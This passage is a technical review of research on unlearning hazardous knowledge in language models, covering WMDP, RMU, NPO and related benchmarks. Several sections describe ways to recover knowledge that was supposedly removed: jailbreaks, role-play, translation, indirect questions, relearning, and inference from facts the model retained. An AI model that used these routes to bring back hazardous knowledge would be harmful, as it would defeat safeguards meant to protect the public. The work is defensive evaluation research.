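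For each forget question x with true answer y, the method picks a number i and builds a text ỹ(i) from the first i tokens of the true answer followed by a refusal, such as "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." Half the time i is 0, and otherwise small values are more likely than large ones. At each position t, the loss uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), which is zero when two probability distributions match, to compare the model's prediction p_θ with the target token r_t(i). At positions within the true answer, the target is always the first token of the refusal. The weight w_t gives the first position half of the total. A similar loss on the retain set compares the model being trained with the original, and the method rescales the forget loss so that neither loss dominates.

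Starting from a partial answer is essential. When the team removed that part and trained on the same SUITE data, the share of Challenger facts that at least one question revealed rose from 0% to 48%. The training loss had fallen below one in a million, so the model had learned its training questions almost perfectly. A developer who watched only the loss would not have known that other wordings still revealed nearly half the facts.

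The Challenger results probably overstate how well the methods work, because the team chose each method's settings by its scores on that topic. The other topics are a fairer test. When Llama-3.2-3B unlearned all four in turn, JensUn++ left 3% of the facts known on average, but 12% for the Britney Spears topic. JensUn left 14%, NPO 29% and gradient difference 38%. The team then tried questions in French and Spanish, role-play and other jailbreaks, none of which appeared in training. These raised the share of facts known by at most two percentage points. Indirect and reverse questions had already revealed more than the jailbreaks did.

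A model that consistently refuses to state a fact may still be suppressing it rather than have lost it. The team unlearned all four topics at once in three models, then trained the unlearned models further on the retain questions alone. Afterwards, the models unlearned with JensUn++ revealed between 11% and 23% of the forget facts, and those unlearned with JensUn revealed between 18% and 45%, although none of those facts appeared in the extra training.

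*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* concludes that the training data matters at least as much as the method. That holds for NPO, but RMU gained almost nothing from the better data and JensUn++ worked nearly as well without it. This difference matters for hazardous knowledge because a developer must already have a fact to write a reverse question about it. Extra question forms can therefore only help remove facts on the developer's list. A method that handles new forms without seeing them in training has a better chance of removing facts that aren't on the list.

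### How the retain set limits forgetting

When the team trained with the older retain set, the models forgot other facts about the Challenger shuttle as well as the disaster. The original model could answer 44% of questions about these other facts, such as the year of the shuttle's first flight. After unlearning with gradient difference, RMU, JensUn or JensUn++, this fell to 0%. The older retain set covered Apollo, Sputnik and other missions but not Challenger, so the training did nothing to preserve those facts.

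With SUITE's retain set, which includes facts about the shuttle apart from the disaster, JensUn++ scored 36% on new questions of this kind. The forget questions covered the same 25 facts in both runs. The team therefore describes the retain set as defining the "effective forget set", since forgetting spreads from the trained facts until something in the retain set stops it.

Unlearning can partly teach a model to fail on a type of sentence, even when the subject is unrelated to the forgotten facts. Some retain questions in SUITE are worded like a forget question but concern something else, such as how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished a race. Accuracy on these questions fell from 36% to 6% after unlearning with gradient difference on the older set.

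Matching forget and retain questions by format helps to keep forgetting from spreading to neighbouring facts, because the model can't use the format to tell the two sets apart. It can also make forgetting cover more wordings of a fact. Without matching, the share of Challenger facts that at least one question elicited rose from 4% to 40% for gradient difference and from 12% to 28% for NPO.

Protection doesn't always extend beyond the retain questions. After NPO training on the older set, the model's accuracy on the retain questions rose from 28% to 77% because the retain loss had taught it the answers, but its accuracy on new questions about the same missions fell from 36% to 21%. A test that reused the retain questions would have missed this loss of knowledge.

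Forgetting spread to other facts about Challenger, and often to other uses of the word. Removing a whole subject would also require forgetting separate hazardous facts with different vocabulary, and it is much less clear whether forgetting would spread to them. A retain set close to the hazardous subject would protect ordinary science, but it might also stop forgetting before it reached the facts that the developer left out of the forget corpus.

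### How the model first learned the fact

Part of the difficulty may arise before unlearning begins. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) asked whether a fact is harder to remove if the model originally learned it in several wordings. They used two sets of facts about invented people so that they could control every sentence that presented a fact to the model. One set has 862 facts about the lives and families of 100 people, and the other extends TOFU.

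They further trained models such as Llama2-7B and Gemma2-2B on these facts, using either one wording or three for each. They then made the models unlearn some of the facts with gradient ascent or task vectors (one of the subtraction methods in UGBench). Both the unlearning texts and the test used new wordings, so every score measured forgetting across paraphrases.

Their measure follows what happens as unlearning gets stronger. It plots the share of knowledge the model keeps on retain facts against the share left on forget facts, and takes the area under the curve. A value of 0.5 means that the model loses both at the same rate, and higher values mean more selective forgetting. These are the results for gradient ascent with one unlearning text per fact:

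| Facts with three wordings in original training | Gemma2-2B, family facts | Llama2-7B, family facts | Llama2-7B, TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Forget facts only | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Retain facts only | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| All facts | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The forget facts were harder to remove selectively when the model had learned them in several wordings, although the difference on TOFU was tiny. Paraphrasing the retain facts usually helped. When every fact had three wordings, selective removal improved slightly, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the model storing facts in a more organised way. A model trained on the open internet is probably closest to that case, though a hazardous fact that many sources repeat could resemble the second row if the harmless facts around it are rarer.

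In the same experiments, adding paraphrases to the forget corpus helped only with some combinations of method and data. For Llama2-7B models that had learned each family fact in one wording, using three unlearning texts per fact instead of one raised the score with task vectors from 0.62 to 0.69. On TOFU the extra texts made no difference, and with gradient ascent the gain on the family facts was only 0.01.

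Wu and colleagues also trained models on paragraphs that mix several facts about one person. Removing one of those facts while keeping the others was almost impossible for Llama2-7B on the family facts, with scores of 0.49 to 0.56. Giving each fact its own sentence within the paragraph raised the scores to between 0.60 and 0.69. Research papers and textbooks also pack several facts into a passage, so a hazardous fact may be hard to separate from the harmless ones the model learned with it.

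### Rewordings of hazardous questions

All these experiments use public or invented facts, and the models have between 1.3 billion and 9 billion weights. The models learned many of these facts in a short burst of extra training, whereas models learn hazardous knowledge from many documents throughout their original training. Larger models may also store that knowledge differently or be better at recognising a subject from an indirect description.

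A few researchers have reworded WMDP questions. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) points out that an unlearned model may react to technical vocabulary, in which case it could still answer a question put in everyday words. RMU's behaviour with the word "Challenger" fits this idea well. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) tests rewording on a Zephyr model unlearned with RMU. It uses versions of WMDP's biology questions with the technical terms removed, versions written as a conversation or a poem, and versions with irrelevant text added. On most measures, accuracy stayed within a few points of the original score.

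RMU therefore held up much better here than on the Challenger facts, and several differences between the tests could account for this. The WMDP test reports averages, while SUITE counts a fact as known if any variant reveals it. The forget corpus for the Zephyr model consisted of research papers rather than questions about 25 facts, which may have tied the disruption to a broader set of words. A multiple-choice question also includes the correct answer among its options, and the words in those options may trigger the disruption even when the question is worded plainly. Finally, none of the WMDP rewordings closely matches SUITE's indirect or reverse questions, where RMU did worst.

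## Does forgetting spread to facts connected with the trained ones?

Suppose a model knows three facts about a family: Ada is Ben's mother, Ben is Cleo's father, and Ada is Cleo's grandmother. A developer can put the grandmother fact in the forget corpus and train until the model no longer gives it, however the question is worded. But if the model still knows the two parent facts, anyone can ask for them and work out that Ada is Cleo's grandmother. The unlearning succeeds only if the model also forgets at least one of the parent facts, neither of which was in the corpus.

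### When a fact can no longer be deduced

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, turn this requirement into a definition. Let K be the set of facts the model knows before unlearning, R a list of rules for deducing facts from other facts, and U the set of facts the model loses. Ω(K∖U, R) stands for everything that follows from the remaining facts when one applies the rules as often as possible. The model has deeply unlearned a fact k if

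$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\; R)$$

If the model loses k but k still follows from what it kept, the unlearning is superficial.

Several different deletions can satisfy the definition. Suppose the model also knows that Ben and Dan are full brothers and that Ada is Dan's mother. Together, these facts imply that Ada is Ben's mother.

| Facts the model loses | Does "Ada is Cleo's grandmother" still follow? |
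|---|---|
| The grandmother fact | Yes, from the two parent facts |
| The grandmother fact; Ada is Ben's mother | Yes, through Dan |
| The grandmother fact; Ben is Cleo's father | No |
| The grandmother fact; Ada is Ben's mother; Ada is Dan's mother | No |
| The grandmother fact; Ada is Ben's mother; Ben and Dan are brothers | No |

The three deletions that work are all minimal, meaning that if the model kept any one of the listed facts, the grandmother fact would follow again. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer one of them over another. A developer would want the one that does the least damage, but can't choose it directly with current training methods.

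Wu and colleagues score unlearning with two numbers. Recall compares the facts the model lost with each minimal deletion U* and takes the best match:

$$\text{recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

Accuracy is the share of all the other facts that the model still knows. A perfect method would score 1 on both.

Recall below 1 is hard to interpret. In the second row of the table, the model has lost two of the three facts in a minimal deletion, so recall is 0.67, yet the grandmother fact can still be deduced with certainty. High recall means the model is close to deep unlearning, but it doesn't guarantee that the deduction fails.

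### Forgetting one fact about an invented family

To test this, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people across four generations, with 400 facts about family relationships and 300 about birth years, birthplaces and jobs. They also wrote 48 rules for deducing relationships. They used invented data because real databases were too incomplete. Some listed country A as a neighbour of country B but not B as a neighbour of A.

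Researchers trained four models on these facts and then had each model unlearn a single relationship. They repeated the experiment for 55 relationships. For more than half of the relationships in the data, a search found between 6 and 17 different minimal deletions, some of which contained more than ten facts.

The methods were gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and Who's Harry Potter, which lowers the probability of words that an overtrained copy of the model favours. None used a retain set. The table shows accuracy on the other facts at settings strong enough for recall to exceed 0.8.

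| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vectors | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

Even with the best result, 0.77, the model lost about 160 of its 700 facts to come close to deeply unlearning one. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little loss of accuracy. The larger loss came from making the model forget enough that the target fact could not be deduced from other facts.

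In that best case, the model lost more than 80% of a minimal deletion but only 23% of everything else, so the forgetting did favour the right facts to some extent. This doesn't show that forgetting depends on logical connections, because the facts that imply a relationship usually name the same people. Other results suggest that it depends on similarity. When gradient ascent reached the same recall in the two Llama models, they kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family facts. Most of the lost family facts were the same kind of fact as the target but would have played no part in deducing it.

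Three of the four methods worked better on the larger models, and Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models better capture how facts connect. Four models are too few to test that, since they also differ in age and training data. A retain set would probably have raised the accuracy figures, but it would need to leave out the facts that a minimal deletion must also remove. A developer who put "Ben is Cleo's father" in the retain set would train the model to keep a premise that helps imply the fact it was meant to forget.

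### Inferences that are only probable

Most real knowledge doesn't follow strict rules. For example, someone who oversees a company's operations and signs its executive decisions is probably, but not certainly, its chief executive. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) therefore ask how strongly the facts a model still knows support the forgotten one.

The test starts from the subject of the forgotten fact and uses a public database such as Wikidata to list things that might be connected with it. It then asks the unlearned model whether each connection holds, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as the possible answers. If the model picks "Yes" with enough confidence, the test records the connection and moves on to the next link, up to a fixed number of steps. The confidence threshold is an entropy of 1 bit, which is the entropy of an even split between "Yes" and one other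 answer.

A stronger language model then judges whether the forgotten fact, e, follows from the recorded facts, G, and gives a score f(G, e). The unlearning succeeds at level γ when f(G, e) ≤ γ. An ordinary test, which checks only for e, is the special case in which G contains nothing other than e.

Wei and colleagues found that tests of isolated facts overestimate unlearning, because a model can retain related facts from which the forgotten one can be inferred. In one example, a model that has lost "Mount Fuji is a volcano" still knows that the mountain has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. Even related facts that the model held with low confidence could make a forgotten fact substantially easier to infer. Wei and colleagues used a judge to assess whether the retained facts were enough to infer the forgotten one, and calibrated it against human experts. Calibration matters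 because a capable judge would already know that Mount Fuji is a volcano without this evidence.

Outside knowledge also helps a person who questions the model. If Cleo's birth certificate is public, the model only has to supply "Ada is Ben's mother". The safety condition should therefore count the public facts P as well:

$$k \notin \Omega\big((K \setminus U) \cup P,\; R\big)$$

Some of the minimal deletions don't work because the deleted fact is easy to look up. Making a model forget that Ben is Cleo's father doesn't help if the user can find that fact elsewhere. Much of the background to hazardous knowledge is in textbooks, so unlearning has to remove at least one hard-to-find fact from every line of reasoning that leads to a dangerous conclusion.

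### Conclusions that rest on a forgotten fact

A forgotten fact can also be a premise for deducing other facts. If a model forgets who directed a film, it should have trouble naming the country of citizenship of the film's director. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) test this in *GONE* with facts from Wikidata. They train only on direct questions, then ask multi-hop questions that depend on the forgotten fact and one or two others. A correct answer suggests that the model still has the forgotten fact, or that it stored the conclusion separately. Unlike the family experiment, *GONE* doesn't test whether someone could deduce the forgotten fact from other facts.

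Dahal and colleagues measure how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer. Before unlearning, Mistral-7B missed 58% of the wording on multi-hop questions, while Llama-3-8B missed 11%. Because these starting scores differ so much, the table shows the share of its original score that each model lost, calculated from the published figures.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: direct | Llama-3-8B: multi-hop | Mistral-7B: direct | Mistral-7B: multi-hop |
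|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 17% | 5% | 98% | 47% |
| NPO | 61% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Instruction only | 100% | 94% | 97% | 92% |
| NEDS | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dahal and colleagues' own method, NEDS, combines NPO with training that preserves ten facts closely related to each forgotten one. With the instruction-only method, Llama-3-8B refused to answer 72% of the time.

Gradient ascent on Mistral-7B almost erased the trained facts, but the model kept about half of its performance on conclusions that depend on them. NPO on Llama-3-8B left a similar gap. On Mistral-7B, NPO erased the conclusions along with the facts, so the same method can affect dependent conclusions very differently in two models of similar size.

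Other figures in *GONE* are reasons for caution. NEDS gets a perfect forgetting score of 1.000 on direct questions to Llama-3-8B in the main results, but only 0.062 in a later experiment with the same model and benchmark. In another analysis, the model still assigned an average probability of 79% to the answers it was meant to forget after NEDS. Dahal and colleagues don't reconcile these numbers. Oddly, Llama-3-8B's score for retained facts rose from 0.73 to 0.94 after NPO, which suggests that the score partly reflects how the model phrases its answers. The results show that dependent conclusions can survive unlearning, but they are weak evidence that NEDS removes them.

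### Sentences that a model can learn from the forget corpus

Unlike a family tree, a novel or a collection of virology papers has no explicit rules. Jia and colleagues use a looser test of connection, counting a sentence as related to the forget corpus if training on the corpus makes the sentence more likely.

In one study's first experiment, researchers trained Llama-3-8B on 12 fantasy novels and fan fiction based on them, then used NPO to unlearn one novel. They scored each sentence of that novel's fan fiction with Min-K%, a metric that uses a text's least likely words to estimate whether a model trained on it. They also measured each sentence's distance from the novel in embedding space, using the average of the model's final activations as the embedding. Sentences further from the novel appeared less forgotten. But the model had trained on the fan fiction directly, so Min-K% may simply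 have detected that training.

For the main experiment, Jia and colleagues generated new sentences with a procedure they call Proximal Surrogate Generation:

1. Train a copy of the original model further on the forget corpus.
2. Take a sentence from the corpus and have the original model continue it.
3. Alter the text to push its embedding away from the corpus, using a search technique borrowed from jailbreak attacks.
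4. Have the model rephrase the altered text, with extra weight on words that the further-trained copy prefers.
5. Repeat the last two steps several times, then keep the result only if it passes three filters.

The filter for relatedness requires that

$$\Pr_{\theta_f}(x) - \Pr_{\theta}(x) > \tau$$

where θ is the original model, θ_f is the further-trained copy and τ is the first quartile of the same increase across the corpus. A sentence passes if training raised its likelihood by more than it did for the bottom quarter of the corpus. Another filter demands fluency. The last requires the average distance to the sentence's 100 nearest neighbours in the corpus to be at least 1.5 times what is usual within the corpus.

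The experiment covered three models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B), three forget corpora (a novel, toxic online comments and the WMDP biology papers) and two methods (NPO and RMU). Jia and colleagues scored each of the 18 unlearned models with seven metrics, which gives 126 comparisons between derived sentences and the forget corpus. For each one they calculated the standardized gap

$$d = \frac{\text{mean score on derived sentences} - \text{mean score on the forget corpus}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

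A positive d means the model has forgotten the derived sentences less thoroughly by that metric. The gap exceeded 0.5 in either direction in 77 comparisons, or 61.1%. The novel accounts for about half of these, with 38 of its 42 comparisons above 0.5. The toxic comments had 17 large gaps, two of them negative, and the biology papers had 22, seven of them negative.

### The mixed results on hazardous biology

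The biology results are the most relevant to hazardous knowledge, and they differ in direction. The table covers the six combinations of model and method for the WMDP papers.

| Metric | What it uses | Range of d | Above 0.5 | Below −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Probability of the sentence | 0.28 to 0.98 | 3 | 0 |
| zlib ratio | Likelihood relative to compressed size | −1.56 to −0.92 | 0 | 6 |
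| Min-K% | The least likely words | 0.24 to 0.90 | 1 | 0 |
| Min-K%++ | The same, adjusted for other possible words | −0.46 to 1.02 | 1 | 0 |
| Memorization | How well an optimised prompt recovers the sentence | 0.52 to 1.27 | 6 | 0 |
| Orthogonalization | Likelihood after partly reversing the unlearning | −4.10 to 3.44 | 3 | 1 |
| Logit lens | Predictions from an earlier layer | 0.30 to 0.55 | 1 | 0 |

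Likelihood suggests weaker forgetting of the derived sentences in all six settings, though the gap exceeds 0.5 in only three. The zlib ratio shows a large gap in the opposite direction in all six. However, it divides likelihood by the sentence's compressed size, so a difference in length or repetitiveness between generated sentences and research papers could produce that gap without any difference in forgetting. The memorization metric gives the most consistent evidence of weaker forgetting. Orthogonalization varies too much between models to support a general conclusion.

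These disagreements support Jia and colleagues' main point. When metrics give opposite results on the same sentences in the same model, a developer can't rely on any one of them to show that the knowledge is gone. A good score on the forget corpus also doesn't guarantee a good score on related text.

The experiment is much weaker evidence of how far forgetting spreads under NPO and RMU. Jia and colleagues selected sentences that were distant, and in Llama-3 most of the gaps shrank when they relaxed the distance requirement. They describe the procedure as a way to find counterexamples, so the 61.1% does not estimate how much related knowledge survives unlearning. They also compared scores only after unlearning. Sentences that a model generated itself may have been more predictable than research papers from the start, which would produce a positive gap even if the model had forgotten both equally.

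The link between the derived sentences and the corpus is also loose. Training on a novel makes a model more likely to reproduce its style as well as its facts. A method based on word use matched 87% of the derived sentences to one of the novel's five largest topics, but a method based on another language model's embeddings left 63% outside all its topics. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the optimisation for distance may have caused this mismatch. When they grouped the novel and the retain set together, 90% of the derived sentences fell into topics dominated by the novel, which links the sentences to the book but not to any particular fact in it.

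### How forgetting fades with distance

Measuring how far forgetting spreads requires questions at many distances from the target, chosen without regard to how the unlearned model answers them. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) built such a set for hazardous biology in *RippleBench*. They had a language model assign a topic to each WMDP biology question, which gave 584 topics. For each topic, they retrieved the 1,000 closest Wikipedia articles, and the language model wrote five multiple-choice questions per article. After removing duplicates, they had 352,961 questions.

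For each distance x from the target topic c, they average the accuracy that the model lost:

$$\mathcal{R}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c'\,:\,d(c,c')=x}\big[\,U(\theta,c') - U(\theta',c')\,\big]$$

Here U is accuracy on questions about a topic c′, θ is the original model, and θ′ is the unlearned model. Rinberg and colleagues call the resulting curve the ripple effect. They mainly base the distance d on the similarity between article embeddings, but they also use the order in which the search returns the articles.

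In tests of eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B, accuracy always fell most on the topics closest to the target, and with most methods it recovered further away. With ELM, which trains the model to write as if it lacked the knowledge, accuracy rose smoothly with distance from the target. Gradient difference and TAR, which is meant to resist later retraining, caused steep losses at every distance. ELM produced nearly the same curve in four models, and RMU did so in two, so in these tests the shape of the curve depended mainly on the method. In *GONE*, by contrast, NPO behaved very differently in Llama and Mistral. Neither experiment covers enough combinations of method and model to settle which matters more.

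The curve also depends on when training stops. RMU's accuracy fell steadily across eight checkpoints saved during unlearning, while ELM's dropped sharply at first and then partly recovered.

Rinberg and colleagues also found that the models did much worse on the WMDP questions than on new questions about the most closely related Wikipedia topics. They conclude that unlearning affects only the exact items used in training and leaves the surrounding concepts mostly intact.

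That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The standard WMDP set-up keeps the test questions out of training, so low scores on them already require forgetting to extend beyond the training text. Besides being further from the trained facts, the *RippleBench* questions cover a different kind of material. WMDP tests specialist knowledge in technical language, while *RippleBench* draws on Wikipedia articles, which contain more common facts that a model may have learned from many sources. RMU's usual retain set also consists of Wikipedia articles, so it may protect the kind of material that *RippleBench* tests.

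Distance in *RippleBench* is only a rough measure of connection. For Agent Orange, the herbicide used in the Vietnam War, the closest article is about an album of the same name, and the seventh closest is about the colour orange. Human raters picked the closer of two topics 85% to 97% of the time when one was near and the other far, but did no better than chance when both were far. The averages are therefore more informative about large differences in distance than about small ones.

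The nearest topics also mix knowledge a developer would want to remove with ordinary biology the model should keep. A steep recovery could mean that the unlearning spared harmless science, or that it missed dangerous facts close to the target. Researchers would have to label the questions near the target by hazard as well as distance to tell which had happened.

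## Does forgetting reach hazardous facts the corpus never stated?

Several experiments with RMU are close to a held-out test of hazardous facts, but they don't score facts stated in the forget corpus separately from unstated ones. The results make it likely that forgetting spreads to unstated facts within a subject, but they also show that it doesn't always spread to other subjects.

### The private questions

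While building WMDP, Li and colleagues asked experts to flag any question that contained sensitive information. For biology and chemistry, two more experts then checked each question. Li and colleagues removed 122 sensitive biology questions from the benchmark and kept them as a private test. If a model that does badly on the public questions also does badly on these, the public benchmark is a fair guide to whether a model has knowledge that is too dangerous to publish.

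Li and colleagues first ran the test with CUT, the earlier form of RMU that used novice and expert prompts. CUT lowered accuracy on the public biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% in Zephyr-7B and from 76.3% to 30.9% in Yi-34B. Both models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. In a later version of the study, they repeated the test with RMU on Zephyr-7B alone and again concluded that the public benchmark is a reasonable proxy.

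The private scores appear only in a chart, and with 122 questions, a score near 29% has a margin of error of about 8 points. If Zephyr-7B's true private score after unlearning was 37%, the top of that range, the model would still have lost 70% of its above-chance accuracy on the private questions, compared with 89% on the public ones. The private loss would then be 0.79 times the public loss, so sampling error alone can't hide a large gap between the two sets.

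This is good evidence that the public score tracks the private one, but it is evidence about unstated facts only if the forget corpus left out the facts tested for the private score.

### Could the biology corpus have stated the private facts?

The corpus could contain the facts that the 122 private questions test, because it includes papers from which the experts wrote WMDP's questions. The experts wrote the private questions in the same process and flagged them only afterward. Li and colleagues describe removing these questions from the benchmark, but they don't describe removing the source papers from the corpus.

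The private facts are not secret either. Zephyr-7B answered roughly 65% of the private questions correctly before unlearning, so it must have learned many of the answers from its training text. Li and colleagues note that many benchmark questions came from open-access papers that were probably in that text. An expert might flag a question because it combines scattered findings or points to a dangerous use, even when each finding has already been published.

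The standard RMU run uses only the first 600 of about 25,000 articles. If each private question came from one paper, and those papers were spread evenly through the collection, the 600 articles would include the sources of only about three of the 122 questions. The private test would then be nearly a held-out test, with a generalization ratio close to 1. But Li and colleagues don't describe the order of the articles, and the first 600 may not be typical of the rest.

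Even if the corpus leaves out the paper an expert used for a fact, other papers in the corpus may state the same fact. Pal and colleagues print two passages from the corpus. One lists the bacteria that laboratories most often find in urine samples, with the antibiotics they resist, and the other describes how researchers use viruses to deliver vaccines. Many papers repeat this kind of background in their opening paragraphs.

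People with access to the private questions could settle this without publishing them. They could search the 600 articles for each of the 122 facts, delete the passages that state them, repeat the unlearning and check whether the private score still falls. If it did, that would suggest unlearning can remove red knowledge without developers having to write it down.

### Why the cybersecurity corpus covers less of its test

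The cybersecurity corpus is less closely tied to its questions. Li and colleagues searched GitHub for about twenty phrases, such as "red team" and "dynamic analysis", rather than starting from the source documents for particular questions. They then used a language model to filter the results, instructing it to accept passages with enough technical detail for a reader to carry out an operation and to reject textbooks, licences and general resources that lack such detail. The corpus therefore contains practical instructions on the benchmark's topics, but it may not contain the answer to a given question.

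Such a corpus probably couldn't state the answers to many of the questions. In the early version of the benchmark, 1,090 of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions were listed under assembly review, function review and packet dissection. Judging by these names, the model has to interpret code or network traffic included in the question. A document can explain how to read such material, but it can't give the answer for a snippet it doesn't contain.

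RMU nevertheless brings the cybersecurity score close to chance. In tests by Pal and colleagues, Zephyr-7B's score fell from 44.5% to 26.4%. If the corpus covers only part of the test, this looks like strong evidence that forgetting spreads beyond the facts in the corpus.

The low starting score weakens that argument. A model that scores 44.5% on four-option questions knows the answers to only about 26% of them, if it guesses blindly at the rest. Only the questions it knew can show forgetting, and they may not be representative. The model is most likely to have learned facts that appear often on GitHub, and a GitHub corpus is most likely to state those same facts. The corpus could therefore omit the answers to most of the questions and still cover most of what the model knew. A proper measure of coverage would include only the questions that the model answered reliably before unlearning.

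### A method that depends on coverage

Incomplete coverage matters more for some methods than for others. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses no retain set and forgets selected words within each text. The paper observes that, even in memorised text, the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability tend to be names, dates and technical terms, while the more probable ones are punctuation and common phrases. By default, the method selects the least probable half of the tokens in each forget text, excluding an opening stretch where the model has too little context.

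At each selected position t, the method builds a target distribution from the original model's predictions. In its simpler form, and leaving aside a step that keeps only the most likely tokens, the target is

$$q_t(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } v = x_t \\[4pt] \dfrac{p_\theta(v\,|\,x_{<t})}{1 - p_\theta(x_t\,|\,x_{<t})} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here x_t is the token that comes next in the forget text, v is any possible token, and p_θ(v|x_<t) is the probability the original model gives v after the preceding text. The target gives the true token zero probability and divides its original probability among the other tokens. At positions the method didn't select, the target is the original prediction, so the ordinary words in the forget text serve as a retain set.

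With the Tessel Valley sentence, this would train the model not to predict "8:10" after "The morning express leaves Arnby at", while preserving the rest of the sentence's grammar. The text doesn't mention the last evening train from Durrow, so the training never targets its departure time. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the released WMDP corpus doesn't contain every concept the questions test, and that their method cannot demote a concept that never appears.

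RMU has no equivalent restriction. It disrupts the activations on the whole passage, including the technical prose around the fact, and that prose resembles passages about facts the corpus left out. The two methods might therefore produce very different generalization ratios from the same corpus. The main experiments in *SHRED* don't measure this, because they use four other benchmarks that test how well a model forgets specified people, books, articles and facts.

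Batch size, the number of texts that contribute to each update, may also affect how far forgetting spreads. Hu and colleagues varied it from 1 to 40 on TOFU's invented authors and found that small batches better preserved the model's other abilities. Hu and colleagues suggest that a large batch averages away what is particular to each text and leaves the features that the texts share, so the damage spreads. If this conjecture is right, a developer who wants to remove a whole subject may need some of the spread that they wanted to avoid, because the shared features connect the corpus to the facts it omits.

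### Unlearning from a small sample

A more revealing experiment is to shrink the corpus until it can't plausibly state most of the tested facts. Pal and colleagues drew random samples from the biology and cybersecurity forget corpora, applied unlearning to Zephyr-7B with each sample, and averaged the results over five draws. They measure unlearning as 100% minus accuracy. The table converts this to accuracy, with the same model's MMLU score in brackets.

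| Training | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 64.7% (58.5%) | 44.5% (58.5%) |
| RMU, whole corpus | 30.5% (57.5%) | 26.4% (57.9%) |
| RMU, random 10% | 27.6% (56.7%) | 26.0% (58.0%) |
| RMU, random 5% | 28.0% (56.7%) | 26.7% (57.9%) |
| NPO, whole corpus | 25.9% (52.2%) | 31.8% (56.8%) |
| NPO, random 10% | 25.5% (50.7%) | 31.8% (56.9%) |
| NPO, random 5% | 27.5% (54.1%) | 32.8% (57.2%) |

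Unlearning with a random 5% of the corpus lowered the scores about as much as unlearning with all of it. Pal and colleagues call this the coreset effect, since a coreset is a small part of a dataset that can stand in for the whole. RMU came close to its full effect with as little as 1%, while NPO needed about 5%.

RMU normally goes through the corpus once, but a single pass over the small samples did not match the effect of the whole corpus. With 1% of the biology corpus, RMU needed more than 70 passes. Pal and colleagues describe their full condition as standard unlearning, which uses 600 articles, so 1% would be six articles. In 70 passes over six articles, the model processes an article 420 times, compared with 600 times in the standard run, so it gets a similar amount of training from far fewer texts.

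The longer training may also explain why the samples slightly outperformed the whole corpus on biology. The table therefore shows only that most of the articles added little to the measured result, not that a smaller corpus is better.

### How many answers could thirty articles contain?

The 5% sample would be 30 articles, and the biology test has 1,273 questions. If the model guesses at random whenever it hasn't learned the answer, its score of 64.7% before unlearning implies that it had learned about 673 answers, and its score of 28.0% afterwards implies that it retained about 50. If the model lost only answers stated in the sample, each article would have to contain, on average, about 21 different answers that the model had learned. That is hard to believe, since training uses only a fragment of each article.

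One can turn this argument into a lower limit on how far forgetting spread. Let s be the share of the answers the model originally knew that the sample states. The overall share of above-chance accuracy that the model lost, L, is then an average of the losses on stated and unstated facts:

$$L = s\,L_{stated} + (1-s)\,L_{unstated}$$

The model can't lose more than everything it knew about the stated facts, so L_stated is at most 1 unless the model falls below chance. Therefore

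$$L_{unstated} \;\geq\; \frac{L - s}{1 - s}$$

For RMU with 5% of the biology corpus, L is (64.7 − 28.0)/(64.7 − 25), or about 0.925.

| Share of known answers that the sample states | Least possible loss on the unstated ones |
|---|---|
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 85% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 25% |

Unlearning could have left accuracy on the unstated facts unchanged only if the 30 articles stated more than 92% of the answers. If they stated half, which seems like a high estimate, the model must have lost at least 85% of its above-chance accuracy on the other half. Because the loss on stated facts is at most 100%, the generalization ratio would also be at least 0.85.

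The conclusion depends on the sample size. If Pal and colleagues drew their 5% from all 25,000 articles, the sample would contain 1,250 articles, or about one per question, and stated facts could account for much more of the loss. Their description of the full condition suggests the sample had 600, and the results with 1% strengthen the argument whichever figure is right.

### Why this is not a held-out test

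In their coreset experiment, Pal and colleagues held out some articles but scored the model on the same full set of questions each time. A question might test a fact found in the sampled articles, the held-out articles, both, or neither. They report one average over all the questions, so we can't tell how well forgetting generalizes from facts in the sample to facts outside it.

The drop in scores on facts the corpus never stated also needs to be compared with any drop on harmless biology, because a steady MMLU average can hide damage to nearby subjects such as introductory virology. Some of the forgetting in the coreset experiment may be such damage. Separately, the low scores could mean that the knowledge was removed or only suppressed, and the lower limit above applies in both cases.

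Each of the five random draws includes different articles, so a given fact may be in the training text in one run and absent in another. An experimenter could find which articles state the answer to each question, then compare the model's accuracy on that question between runs with and without those articles. Each question would serve as its own control, so differences in difficulty between trained and held-out facts would not affect the comparison. This would work best with weaker unlearning. At 28%, the model is so close to chance that any difference would be hard to see, whereas a score around 45% would leave room for accuracy to fall further on stated facts than on unstated ones.

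### Shared words or repeated facts

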